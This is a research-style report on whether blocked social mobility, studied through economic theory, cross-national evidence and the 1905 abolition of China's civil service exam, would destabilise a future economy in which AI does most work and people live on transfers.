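# Blocked social mobility and political instability as a guide to the risks of an AI transition

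## The question and the economy it assumes

Social mobility is the movement of people up and down the ranks of a society. Unrest has often occurred in societies that block it, or that train more people for high positions than there are positions to fill. Most people who rise today do so by training, finding a job and winning promotion. If artificial intelligence came to do most of the work, that route would close for almost everyone, and most people would live on money from the state or from a fund. Would blocked mobility still be dangerous in such a *transfer economy*, or is it dangerous only where people work for a living?

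The economist Branko Milanovic (2026) expects trouble in the society that AI might produce, which he divides into four classes in his August essay *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. The bottom class is a "surplus population" of people whose skills AI has made useless or who would need at least five years of retraining, and who live on payments from the state. Above them, a large class of service workers does the jobs that AI cannot yet do, for low to moderate wages and under constant threat of dropping into the class below. The third class combines high pay with high income from capital, and the top class is the extremely rich, who could number in the thousands.

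Milanovic thinks that a surplus population of 15 or 20 percent of the labour force would become a political problem, and that transfers would not remove it. The payments would be much lower than the wages they replaced, and he calls it naive to believe that enough money to survive on would make people happy. He also thinks a large group of people with nothing to do would be destabilising by its mere presence. Rich countries with advanced AI, having lost their middle class, could in his view be more turbulent than poorer ones that kept theirs, the reverse of a familiar belief of the last century.

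Milanovic offers this as a sketch and says that concrete answers are impossible at this stage. His claim about idleness has the least support, since he names no case in which people living on transfers rebelled. His two precedents, the fall of the Roman republic and the struggle between oligarchic clans in post-Communist Russia, instead illustrate how one of the very rich might recruit the discontented against the others. It remains unclear whether idle people are dangerous without such a patron.

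Trouble could also start in a higher class. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (September 2026), Milanovic and Nils Gilman turn to the third of the four classes, which they call homoploutic, from the Greek for "equally rich". Its members are in the top tenth of Americans by income from work, income from capital and total income. They make up roughly 30 percent of the top tenth, or 3 percent of the population, compared with less than 1 percent in Mexico. Their share has grown since the early 1980s, while income inequality has risen and mobility between generations has fallen.

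Having both a salary and a portfolio protects these people, because the salary covers a bad year on the stock market and the portfolio covers the loss of a job. The essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts the class's capital income at about $20,500 a person, or more than $80,000 for a household of four, while 60 percent of American households have almost none. Milanovic and Gilman argue that AI is about to end the arrangement in which the same people hold the best jobs and much of the capital.

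A month earlier Milanovic had written that this class might grow, because high earners can buy shares in the most profitable sectors. The two views may differ mainly about timing, since people become owners only if they buy enough before their pay falls. A household that lost its salary but kept $80,000 a year in dividends and rent would not be poor, but its educated, well-connected adults would have lost their social position and would have a reason to resent it. Much of the historical evidence on unrest is more about people like them than about the destitute.

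### Terms

*Relative mobility* is the degree to which a person's rank in society is independent of their parents' rank. The standard example is a janitor's son who becomes a doctor. Beckfield (2019), in *Rising inequality is not balanced by intergenerational mobility*, observes that many Americans accept a large gap between janitors' and doctors' incomes as long as a janitor's child can become a doctor. *Absolute mobility* is whether people end up better off than their parents, whatever their rank. A bus driver whose mother also drove a bus, but who can afford a bigger house than she could, has moved up in absolute terms but not in relative terms.

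Everybody can become richer than their parents, but one person can rise in rank only if another falls. A transfer economy could therefore have high absolute mobility and almost no relative mobility. If AI kept raising output and the state distributed the gains, each generation might live better than the last, while inherited shares in the AI companies determined each person's rank.

The economist Danny Quah (2020) gives some reason to think that people would put up with this. In more than 80 percent of the economies where inequality has risen since 2000, the average income of the poorer half rose too, and Quah finds that political upheaval depends more on people's well-being, and on how they expect it to change, than on inequality. But in nearly all of those economies most families lived by work, so the comparison can't be used to judge whether a rising allowance reassures people as a rising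 wage does.

*Status* is a person's or group's standing in the eyes of others. *Status loss* is a fall in the standing that people hold or expected to hold, and it can happen without any loss of income. For example, a translator might receive a monthly payment from the state equal to her old fees but no longer have any clients. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask how humans can maintain their status in a world of mass automation. High rank is also a *positional good*, valuable because most people do not have it, so AI could not give everyone a seat in the cabinet, though it might give everyone a good doctor.

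An *elite aspirant* is a person who seeks and has prepared for a position of high income, rank or power. A law graduate who has spent three years studying for the judges' examination is an elite aspirant, whether or not she passes.

*Political instability* means events outside routine politics. The mildest are demonstrations, such as a march of jobless graduates on a ministry, and riots, in which crowds burn or loot. A coup is a seizure of power by people already inside the state, typically military officers. In a revolution, a movement from outside the state overturns the rulers and often the social order too. In a civil war, organised armies fight over the state. An election that sweeps out every established party is also an upheaval, but it takes place within the rules, so this report calls it an *electoral upheaval*. The report uses a separate term because evidence that a group votes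 for radical parties does not show that it would take up arms.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners for their property. A single firm has a labour share too. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 of that goes to the bakers, its labour share is 60 percent.

The literature on revolt distinguishes grievance from opportunity. A *grievance* is a reason to revolt. *Opportunity* is the means and the chance to do it: time, money, organisation, weapons, a hesitant army, or a faction at the top in search of followers. Either can exist without the other. Prisoners have many grievances but seldom bring down a government, while a colonel with a loyal regiment may need hardly any grievance to do so. An important part of opportunity is *leverage*, the ability to harm the interests of rulers or owners, for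 example by stopping work, as train drivers can. Milanovic's surplus population would have grievances and free time, but it would gain no leverage from a strike because the economy would not need its labour.

### How near this economy is

As of December 2026 the transfer economy is hypothetical, and most American adults who want work have it. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, the labour force shrank by a million over the year, and hourly wages rose by 3 percent while inflation was 3.7 percent. The evidence on young workers in jobs exposed to AI is mixed (Leigh 2026, *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*).

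The labour share has moved further. It fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). AI cannot account for most of that drop, because the share had already fallen to roughly 54 to 57 percent in the years after 2010 (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). These figures cover business outside farming. For the economy as a whole, employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). On either measure, about half of income still goes to labour, far more than would in a transfer economy, where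 labour would earn very little.

Forecasts of when AI could do most work differ by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this would take most of a decade. He changed his mind because of how quickly AI worked through open problems in mathematics, and because of signs that it already accelerates AI research. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

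Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo traced their disagreement to one feedback loop. If AI systems research their own successors with a fixed supply of computing power, and each generation finds enough improvements to speed up the next, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a sceptical view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models with superhuman engineering skill within a few years, but not models of a dramatically different kind.

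Some of these dates refer to different events. Patel's is when AI could match any expert, while Erdil's is when AI does the work, which also depends on robots, regulation and the habits of employers. Patel expects short timelines but, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

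The economist Paul Krugman doubts that the present AI boom will cause mass unemployment. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), he notes that a large data centre costs about $8 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once built. There are about $700,000 of fixed assets per American worker, so the same sum invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman reads the evidence as showing that the money for data centres has come out of other investment, and he argues that the boom therefore lowers the demand for labour. A week later, in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he concluded that wages would grow more slowly or even fall in real terms, and the labour share would drop faster, while most people kept their jobs. He added that this could bring social unrest and strengthen a small class of the extremely wealthy.

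Krugman's argument depends only on where capital goes, so it does not require AI to replace any workers. It is therefore a good guide to the next few years, but not to an economy in which AI can do most jobs. It also describes how owners could pull ahead of workers financially long before anyone needed transfer payments to live on.

### The transition, the later state and the test

Milanovic's four classes belong to a *transition*, in which some people have lost their work for good and others still earn. A person who lost her job last year knows what she had and can see neighbours who kept theirs. People who still work in power stations, hospitals and police forces can refuse to work. In the *later state*, few people earn anything, and eventually most adults will never have expected to. Grievances based on a remembered salary or a neighbour's pay would presumably fade by then, though envy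 of the owners might not. Only the few workers the economy still needed, if any, would have the power to strike.

History is a better guide to the transition, because almost every revolt on record took place in a society where most adults worked and rulers needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. The length of the transition also matters. If Patel is right and businesses adopt AI as fast as it improves, millions of people could, within a few years, lose the careers they trained for. Under Erdil's median estimate, many of them would retire before that happened, and their children would have time to choose other careers.

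Transfers, too, can take several forms. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), Milanovic lists a guaranteed minimum income, shares in the leading AI companies that citizens may not resell, and nationalisation, with the profits going into a fund that pays everyone. He thinks a guaranteed income may solve the economic problem but leave psychological and social ones, since work gives people more than money. The forms also differ in who controls the source of the income. A government can cut an allowance in its next budget, but it would have to expropriate citizens to take away their shares.

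A mechanism from the historical record carries over to such an economy if it meets three conditions. First, its cause must still be present. If competition for high office drives unrest, for example, there must still be high offices and people who want them. Second, the mechanism must not depend on wages or jobs, as a dispute over pay does. Third, its effect must still be able to threaten the political order. In most of history, this meant that the discontented could withhold something their rulers needed or find allies who commanded soldiers or money.

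Milanovic's claim about the surplus population only partly passes this test. The cause, a large group of people with no work and low payments, is assumed. The claim depends partly on wages. Some of the resentment comes from the gap between the payment and the old salary, and would weaken among people who never had a salary, but boredom and low standing would not require that comparison. The effect is doubtful, because people without work have little to withhold. They might stay quiet because they are content with what they get, or because they can see that protest would achieve nothing. These look much the same from the outside, and we could tell them apart only if the payments shrank or somebody powerful offered to lead them.

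## Blocked upward mobility: theory and cross-national evidence

In most countries a few very high incomes pull up the average, so most people earn less than the average. They would gain if all income were divided equally, as long as dividing it did not shrink the total. Yet poor majorities seldom demand equal division, by vote or by force. One explanation is that many expect to be richer later. If that is right, blocking upward mobility removes one reason to tolerate inequality, and countries with little mobility should see more unrest.

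### The tunnel effect

In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, the economists Hirschman and Rothschild (1973) explain this patience by analogy with a traffic jam. A driver is stuck in the left lane of a tunnel where both lanes go the same way and neither is moving. When the right lane starts to move, he is pleased even though he is still stuck, because he infers that the jam has broken and his turn will come. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect foul play and may eventually cross the double line. The *tunnel effect* is his early pleasure, when the good news about his own prospects outweighs his envy of the people moving ahead.

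Their evidence came mostly from Latin America. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half the residents said their situation had got worse over five years, and another three in ten said it had stayed much the same. Most still thought the growth of industry had benefited people like them, and they pointed to jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. The survey is good evidence that poor people can be hopeful while their own lives are not improving, but weaker evidence that hope prevented a revolt, since nobody observed the same favelas without it.

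Hirschman and Rothschild argue that the passage of time is enough to turn supporters of the established order into enemies, because their hope runs out. Rulers may get no warning of this change. In the "J-curve" theory of revolution, by contrast, a sudden downturn after a long improvement sets off the revolt.

A mathematical appendix describes the process. One group's income stands still while another's grows at a steady rate, so the gap between them widens every year. In simplified form, the contentment of the group left behind changes by

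gap × (hope − envy)

and hope shrinks as the group's turn fails to come. Suppose that envy is a constant 0.2, while hope starts at 1 and fades by about 10 percent a year. Contentment then rises for about six years, turns down, and drops below its starting level after about 16. Without any envy it would peak after ten years and sink back towards its starting level, but never below it. In this equation, then, disappointed hope only returns people to where they began, and it takes envy to make them more miserable than that. The driver's suspicion of foul play, which does much of the work in the essay, has no term of its own.

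The tunnel effect arises only if people can see themselves in those who get ahead, so it is weak where the gains go to one ethnic or religious group, or to foreigners. It also depends on how people explain success. If they put it down to luck, they can hope to be lucky next time, but if a central authority makes the important decisions, they are more likely to suspect favouritism. Hirschman and Rothschild concluded that people in centralised economies tolerate less inequality, so these economies have to be more equal than market economies.

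The effect also works in reverse. When a neighbour loses his job, people who still have theirs usually worry that they will be next. An accountant who kept her post while AI replaced half her colleagues might therefore turn against the new order before it had harmed her. This fear may be weaker than the hope people feel when others get ahead. Experiments that Hirschman and Rothschild cite suggest that people tend to attribute others' good fortune to chance but blame accidents on the victims, which lets onlookers feel safe.

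People who rise are not always content either. The old families may still refuse to accept a newly rich merchant socially or let him hold office. The essay suggests that a society is in most danger when the people left behind have lost hope and the newly successful are still resentful, because some of the discontented then have money.

### Why a poor majority might vote against sharing

In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, the economists Benabou and Ok (2001) asked whether poor people who oppose redistribution because they hope to rise must be fooling themselves. It seems they must be. If some people below the average expect to rise above it, everyone richer than they are must expect to be above it too, so the number of people above the average would apparently have to keep growing forever.

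Benabou and Ok showed that such hopes can be realistic if a family's expected future income is a *concave* function of its current income. This means that each extra dollar today raises expected future income, but by less than the dollar before it.

Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 24 and 41. The average is 25, so the middle person would gain 1 from an equal division. Suppose also that each person's next income is ten times the square root of their current one. The table compares this path with three others.

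| Path to the next income | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Average | Middle person compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the square root | 31.6 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 48.2 | 0.8 above |
| Frozen at today's level | 10 | 24 | 41 | 25 | 1 below |
| Doubled for everyone | 20 | 48 | 82 | 50 | 2 below |
| The same for everyone | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | equal |

On the square-root path, the middle person's income doubles, while the richest person's grows by little more than half. The richest person's income no longer raises the average as much, so the middle person ends up above the average without overtaking anybody. An equal division would now reduce her income by 0.8.

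Whether she opposes equal division also depends on how long the policy will last. Over today and the next period, she would get a total of 73.2 with equal division and 73.0 without it, so she would still narrowly favour it. With a third period on the same path, she would get 142.0 with equal division and 143.0 without it, so she would vote against it. Benabou and Ok proved that whenever people know their future incomes, the longer a redistributive policy will last, the fewer people support it.

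If incomes are frozen, the person with the middle income stays below the average and always gains from redistribution. Doubling everyone's income also doubles the gaps, so growth alone does not turn her against redistribution. If everyone gets the same income, she neither gains nor loses from further redistribution.

In the square-root example, the ratio between the highest and lowest incomes shrinks every period, from about 4 today to about 2 in the next period. In real life, luck spreads incomes out again, which explains why the number of people above the average doesn't keep growing. Benabou and Ok's three-class model roughly matches American family incomes in 1990. A third of families have $16,000, 44 percent have $36,000 and 23 percent have $91,000, for an average of about $41,900. A middle-class child has a 31.5 percent chance of reaching the top class and a 38.5 percent chance of falling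 to the bottom, but the top income is high enough to raise the child's expected income to about $45,600, above the average. So 77 percent of families are below the average today, and 67 percent can correctly expect an above-average income for their children, but only 23 percent of the children will get one.

The same pattern appears in records of American families from 1969 to 1986. About 64 percent had less than the average income, but roughly half could expect to be above it in twenty years. However, their incomes could also fall, and redistribution insures people against that. Benabou and Ok calculated that for people with an ordinary dislike of risk, the wish for insurance probably outweighs the hope of rising. Checchi and Filippin (2003) tested the hypothesis in an experiment that varied mobility and inequality, and found that it held under several set-ups. The mechanism therefore seems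 to be real, but perhaps too weak to decide an election in the United States. It also concerns votes on taxes, and most people who want higher taxes on the rich never riot.

### Unrest where mobility is low

In *Social Mobility and Political Instability* (2019), the political scientist Christian Houle built an indicator of social mobility for more than 100 countries and ran what he describes as the first large cross-national test of its effect on instability. He argues that people probably find immobility even more unfair than inequality. People may see a large income gap as a reward for effort, but this is harder to believe if the children of the poor stay poor whatever they do.

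He found that countries with low mobility were more likely to have riots, general strikes, antigovernment demonstrations, political assassinations, guerrilla warfare, revolutions and civil wars. The range is striking because a civil war requires weapons, money and an organisation, which a demonstration can do without. The list doesn't include coups, so the finding mostly concerns challenges from outside the government.

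The cause of this pattern is harder to establish. A weak or corrupt state might both reserve good positions for the children of insiders and fail to keep order, so immobility and unrest could occur together without either causing the other. Unrest can also reduce mobility, for instance when a civil war closes schools that might have helped poor children move up. Statistical controls help only to the extent that researchers can measure the other causes. Comparisons between countries also don't show who is rioting, and the rioters might be students from comfortable homes.

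Mobility between generations usually changes slowly, and a society can adapt to low mobility over a long time by developing customs and beliefs that make a fixed rank seem natural. Comparing countries that have long had low mobility with countries that have long had high mobility may also be of little help in predicting what would happen in a country where AI closed the usual routes upward within ten years.

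It also matters whose mobility is blocked. Tyrrell and Kim (2017), two Heritage Foundation writers who use Houle's results to argue for economic freedom, report in *New Study Shows Political Unrest Often Starts With Lack of Upward Immobility* that Houle found unrest most often begins when people from poor families see little hope of rising, and found no political risk from falling status among the wealthy. This would count against the idea that the main danger comes from well-paid professionals who lose their positions, the class that Milanovic and Gilman worry about. An average over many countries could still miss the effect of these professionals, because they are few and might matter only in the rare cases where they lead a revolt.

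In *Social Mobility and Democratic Attitudes*, Houle and Miller (2019) used survey interviews from 33 democracies and non-democracies in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa to study how people's rise or fall relative to their parents affected their support for democracy. Mobility predicted support even after controlling for education and current economic situation. Two people with the same schooling and standard of living would therefore tend to differ in their support for democracy if one had grown up poor and the other well off.

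Opinions about redistribution did not account for the effect, so Benabou and Ok's mechanism cannot explain it. Houle and Miller propose instead that people in democracies credit or blame the regime for what has happened to them, and that upward mobility makes people more trusting and more attached to personal autonomy. In a transfer economy, the government would be an even more obvious target, because it would set most people's incomes. A monthly payment seems less likely than a successful career to foster autonomy and trust. The effect is on attitudes, though, and people can lose faith in democracy without acting on it.

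More mobility does not always calm people. *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent* tested this idea, which comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on democracy and revolution, in a face-to-face survey experiment in Pakistan in 2012 and 2013. The researchers subtly changed how participants saw their own economic position, how they saw mobility in society as a whole, or both. Discontent often rose most among participants who felt they were falling behind in a society where many people were rising. Because the researchers changed these perceptions themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries, although it measured discontent and not unrest.

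### Which regimes does mobility protect?

If the hope of moving up makes people patient, it should help whoever is in power. *Social mobility and political transitions* (Leventoğlu 2005) examines this idea in a model with a rich and a poor class. In the model, mobility helps a country become democratic, because the rich have less to fear from voters who expect to become rich. It also protects democracies against coups. But it protects dictatorships too, because people who expect to rise are less likely to join a mass movement against the elite.

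Leventoğlu's later model, in *Social Mobility, Middle Class and Political Transitions*, adds a middle class whose support any revolution or coup needs to succeed. A middle-class family may prefer the low taxes of a dictatorship run by the rich, but that government cannot credibly promise to help the family's children if they become poor. Democracy means higher taxes now but more help later. Families that feel secure therefore tend to accept the dictatorship, while those that fear their children will become poor prefer democracy.

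In the basic version of this model, total income and the size of each class stay the same, so every poor child who rises takes the place of a middle-class child who falls. The same increase in mobility can then calm the poor and alarm the middle class. Its effect on a dictatorship depends on which class the rulers rely on. If they rely on a secure middle class, more downward mobility makes revolution more likely. If the middle class already wants democracy, the rulers need the poor to stay quiet, and more upward mobility makes that more likely. Leventoğlu points to South Korea, where the middle class supported the authoritarian government when middle-class people felt secure and demanded democracy in 1987 when they felt vulnerable. In Chile, an insecure middle class backed authoritarian rule in 1973 and sought democracy in the 1980s.

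Mobility can also weaken a democracy without a coup. *Social Mobility and Stability of Democracy* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2018) models voters who choose institutions with their future selves in mind. A middle-class voter who expects to be rich in ten years will want low taxes then, and she can protect her future self by giving poorer people less say in politics today. The middle class may also resist mobility from below because it stands to lose from it, and the rich and the poor may join forces against mobility at the top.

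These are deductions, which the country cases illustrate but do not test. The deductions weaken the claim that mobility is good for stability, since mobility can affect the poor in one way and the class above them in the opposite way. They also assume that each class has some political influence. In Leventoğlu's model, a revolution fails without the middle class. If AI pushed most of that class onto the same allowance as everyone else, it is unclear who would take its place.

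### Institutions, elites and inequality

Forecasters of political instability have found economic grievances less useful for prediction than this theory might suggest. The best-known forecasting model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003, counting civil wars, sudden collapses of democracy or of the state, and mass killings by governments. For each of the 117 outbreaks with usable data, it compared the affected country, two years before the outbreak, with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that remained stable.

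Four facts about a country were enough to classify just over 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable cases correctly: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The type of government was by far the strongest predictor. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where real elections are held but uncompromising blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The odds of instability in such a country were about 37 times those in a full autocracy. Full democracies and full autocracies did not differ significantly in their odds of instability.

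Critics had objected that the measure of factionalism already included some low-level violence, so the model might be using existing conflict to predict conflict. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of factionalism stayed the same. They also tested how well the model would have predicted outbreaks from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data for each forecast. Of 21 outbreaks, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. That fifth also included 233 country-years that were not followed by an outbreak, so even high-risk countries usually stayed stable.

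Income inequality added nothing significant to the model, and neither did ethnic diversity, inflation or oil exports. Goldstone and colleagues explain this by arguing that most countries have people with grievances who might rebel, but a united and competent government can defeat them. Rebels succeed when elites are divided among themselves or at odds with the government.

This does not refute Houle. If his study was the first large test of mobility, earlier null results on inequality do not settle whether mobility affects unrest. The forecasting model also did not cover riots, strikes and demonstrations, three of his seven kinds of unrest. Blocked mobility might also be one reason factions form. In that case, adding mobility to a model that already includes factionalism would improve its forecasts little, even if mobility contributes to instability.

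Economic conditions still helped predict instability. Infant mortality is a common proxy for poverty, and countries at the 75th percentile of infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of instability of countries at the 25th. By these measures, the rich democracies most advanced in AI would be among the countries least at risk, unless AI changed how their elites behaved towards each other.

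The evidence on inequality and civil war also gives little support to a theory based on grievance alone. Justino (2022), in *Revisiting the links between economic inequality and political violence*, notes that older studies found strong correlations, but that more recent ones have consistently failed to find a link between the outbreak of civil war and standard measures such as the Gini coefficient, which summarises how unequally income is spread across individuals. Inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups may matter more. In her account, mobilisation turns violent when groups are hostile to each other and each is well organised internally. A poor region with its own language and churches already has networks that can be used to organise a rebellion, whereas the poorest tenth of a country may have nothing in common except low incomes.

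Grievances do seem to lead people to protest. Brookings' *Why are people protesting?*, a commentary on data for 118 countries from 2007 to 2014, reports more peaceful protests and strikes during slowdowns, recessions and periods when more people said they were suffering. It reports no sign that more suffering made civil war more likely. These results fit the view that discontent is enough to produce protests but that civil war also requires organisation, resources and a vulnerable government. Houle's finding that low mobility is associated with both demonstrations and civil war is therefore more surprising for civil war, and the evidence for a causal effect there is correspondingly less secure.

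### Would fixed incomes end hope, or end comparison?

Any visible improvement in other people's lives can raise hope or envy, so the tunnel effect does not depend on wages. But a transfer economy would lack most of the conditions that Hirschman and Rothschild thought necessary for hope. Recipients would see no way to become owners of AI companies, because no course of study or promotion would lead there. A central authority would set the payments, so people would tend to see favouritism in any differences in payment.

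There might then be no early years of tolerance. With hope at zero in the equation above, contentment starts to fall in the first year, at a speed that depends on envy and on how fast the owners pull ahead. A payment that rose in step with the economy would have the same effect as the doubled incomes in the table. Most people would remain below the average and would have a lasting reason to vote for larger payments. They would also lose the motive that Benabou and Ok identified for leaving the rich alone.

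But people might also compare themselves with others less. They judge their progress largely by relatives, neighbours and acquaintances. If they all received the same payment, nobody nearby would be getting ahead, and the owners might be too few and too remote for comparison. In the tunnel, the driver is dejected while both lanes stand still and becomes furious only after watching the other lane move without him. Fixed incomes would return most people to the position of the driver when both lanes are stopped, unless they spent their free time watching the lives of the rich on their phones.

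During the transition, people living on transfers would see neighbors who still earned salaries, and might feel what the Pakistani participants felt when they seemed to be falling while others rose. Whether their resentment would threaten a government is less certain, because Goldstone and colleagues' results suggest that divided elites matter more than the number of discontented people.

A government could try to preserve some hope of advancement by letting chance affect wealth, for instance by allowing citizens to trade shares or by holding lotteries. People who attribute success to chance can still expect to succeed later. People may also hope for rank or office instead of money, as candidates for China's imperial civil service exam did, and a fixed income would neither satisfy nor remove that hope.

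## Closing a route into the elite: China's civil service exam, 1905 to 1911

Countries with little upward mobility tend to have more unrest, but comparing countries cannot easily show which of the two causes the other. The end of China's civil service exam offers a sharper test because some parts of the country lost far more by it than others. The exam had for centuries been the main way for a commoner to enter the elite when the imperial court abolished it on 2 September 1905. Six years later a revolution brought down the Qing dynasty and ended two thousand years of imperial rule. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, found that the places with the most to lose from abolition became more likely to produce revolutionaries.

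### What the exam offered

The exam dated from 605, and from 1368 the Ming and then the Qing dynasty recruited the elite mainly through it. Candidates wrote essays on Confucian texts and had to pass each level before trying the next. The table follows the account in Bai and Jia's (2015) draft of the same title.

| Level | Title of those who passed | Their average age | What passing gave |
|---|---|---|---|
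| Prefecture | Literatus | 24 | Freedom from taxes and corporal punishment; a chance to manage local affairs, assist officials or teach |
| Province | Recommended man | 30 | Eligibility for lower offices |
| Nation | Presented scholar | 35 | A good chance of high office |

The men who had passed the exam and their immediate families made up the gentry, about 2 percent of the population. Few of them became officials, so for most the reward was the rank itself, with the local influence and income it brought.

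At least two million men registered for each round of the lowest exam and competed for about 30,000 places, so roughly 1.5 percent passed. They could try as often as they liked. If every attempt had carried the same chance, a man who sat the exam ten times would have had a 14 percent chance of ever passing. The system therefore kept a great many men hopeful by promoting very few of them. Candidates also had to study for years. By one estimate, a family of five needed about an acre and a half of land to support one candidate, and 30 to 40 percent of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for gifted boys from poorer homes.

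The court worked hard to make the exam look fair. Clerks copied every essay so examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor had 56 officials in one province executed for selling degrees. Historians estimate that 40 to 60 percent of successful candidates had no father or grandfather with a degree, though counting uncles and cousins would lower that share.

Scholars dispute how far merit decided careers. *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* (Bai and Jia, 2026) traced 24,269 men who took the national exam under the Qing and found that ties to powerful examiners helped them reach high office. These ties helped most when a man had also done well in the exam, so his success still looked earned. *Meritocracy Reimagined* (Peng, 2025) argues that the usual picture of a meritocracy is too simple, because men reached power by several paths, the exam tested literature and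 ethics, and some regions had much better access to office than others. But candidates' patience depends on how good they think their chances are, and two million men at a time thought theirs were good enough to justify years of work.

By 1900 many Chinese intellectuals blamed the exam for the country's weakness. China had lost one war after another to foreign powers since 1839, and its future officials were still memorising classics instead of learning science or engineering. In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase the exam out over ten years. Then Japan, which had modernised its schools, defeated Russia, and the Empress Dowager Cixi ended the exam at once. The memorandum she endorsed admitted that China lacked the money and teachers for enough modern schools. It argued that as long as the exam existed, students would keep trying their luck at it and stay away from the new schools.

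After abolishing the exam, which had been open to commoners, the government favoured men with a foreign education and gave them titles modelled on the old ones. Gentry families could send their sons to study abroad, but most commoners could not afford to.

### Measuring what each place lost

Each of China's 262 prefectures, the districts below the provinces, had a quota of men who could pass the lowest exam. The government set the quotas in 1724, raised them during the Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s and 1860s to reward areas that helped fight it, and fixed them again in 1873. They followed population only loosely. Officials usually gave a county 8, 12, 15 or 20 places according to its administrative importance, and added more for the prefecture as a whole. Young men in two similar prefectures could therefore have quite different chances of passing, and the prefecture with more places per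 head lost more when the exam was abolished in 1905.

To measure revolt, Bai and Jia used the membership lists of six underground revolutionary organisations, which became public after the revolution. The lists name 1,277 people who joined between 1900 and 1906 and whose home prefecture is known. For each prefecture and year, Bai and Jia recorded whether anyone from there had joined, then tested whether the gap between high-quota and low-quota prefectures widened after the abolition. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything permanent about a prefecture, such as a rebellious tradition. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole province in a given year, and for each prefecture's population, area, coast, rivers, cities and foreign trade.

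The *Supplement to "Elite Recruitment and Political Stability"* (Bai and Jia, 2016) gives results for each year. From 1901 to 1904, the gap between high-quota and low-quota prefectures in the likelihood of producing new revolutionaries was no larger than in 1900. By the same comparison, a prefecture with twice the quota per head was about 11 percentage points more likely to produce them in 1905 and about 9 points more likely in 1906. With every control included, these figures fall to 9 and 6 points, and the 1906 figure is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

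The 2015 draft put the average effect for the two years at 7.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of the quota measure, almost exactly a doubling. The published estimates are close to that. Bai and Jia described 7.7 points as about 48 percent of the mean, since 16 percent of prefectures produced a revolutionary in an average year. That comparison somewhat overstates the relative size of the effect, because the years before 1905, when few people joined anywhere, lower the mean.

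The membership lists stop in 1906 because the largest organisation split the following year. To study the revolution itself, Bai and Jia used a map of uprisings that a Tokyo newspaper printed on 3 November 1911, about three weeks after the revolt in the city of Wuchang that began the collapse. In the draft, places with twice the quota per head were about five percentage points more likely to have an early uprising, a difference equal to a third of the average likelihood. This is weaker evidence than the membership lists because it compares places at a single moment and cannot separate the quota's effect from that of permanent differences between them.

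### Was it the exam?

Prefectures with generous quotas tended to be richer and more important, so other events around 1905 could have affected them differently. The flat results before 1905 are the best evidence that these places were not already becoming more radical, but the lists contain few revolutionaries from those years, so a small trend might not show. Bai and Jia therefore also examined 92 counties in Guangdong, the southern province where the movement started and where records go back to 1894. There too, counties with high quotas had more revolutionaries only after the abolition. China's defeat by Japan in 1895, the failed reforms of 1898 and the humiliating peace with the foreign powers in 1901 produced no similar effect.

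The Revolutionary Alliance, by far the most important of the six organisations, was founded in August 1905, weeks before the court abolished the exam on 2 September. It might therefore have recruited in high-quota places even if the exam had continued. However, the Alliance recorded when its members joined, and quotas were unrelated to membership in July and August but related to it after 2 September. This check is helpful, but the earlier sample is small because only a quarter of the year's recruits joined before that date.

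The Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901 served as a placebo test, a case in which exam quotas should have had no effect. The Boxers shared the later revolutionaries' hostility to foreign powers, but most of them were landless peasants who would never have sat the exam. As expected, quotas did not predict where they rose. This makes it unlikely that high-quota prefectures were just more violent or more nationalist, although a peasant revolt is weak evidence of the mood of the educated.

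Bai and Jia also used two *instruments*, which are sources of more or less accidental variation in the quotas. An instrument helps only if it affects the outcome through the quota alone.

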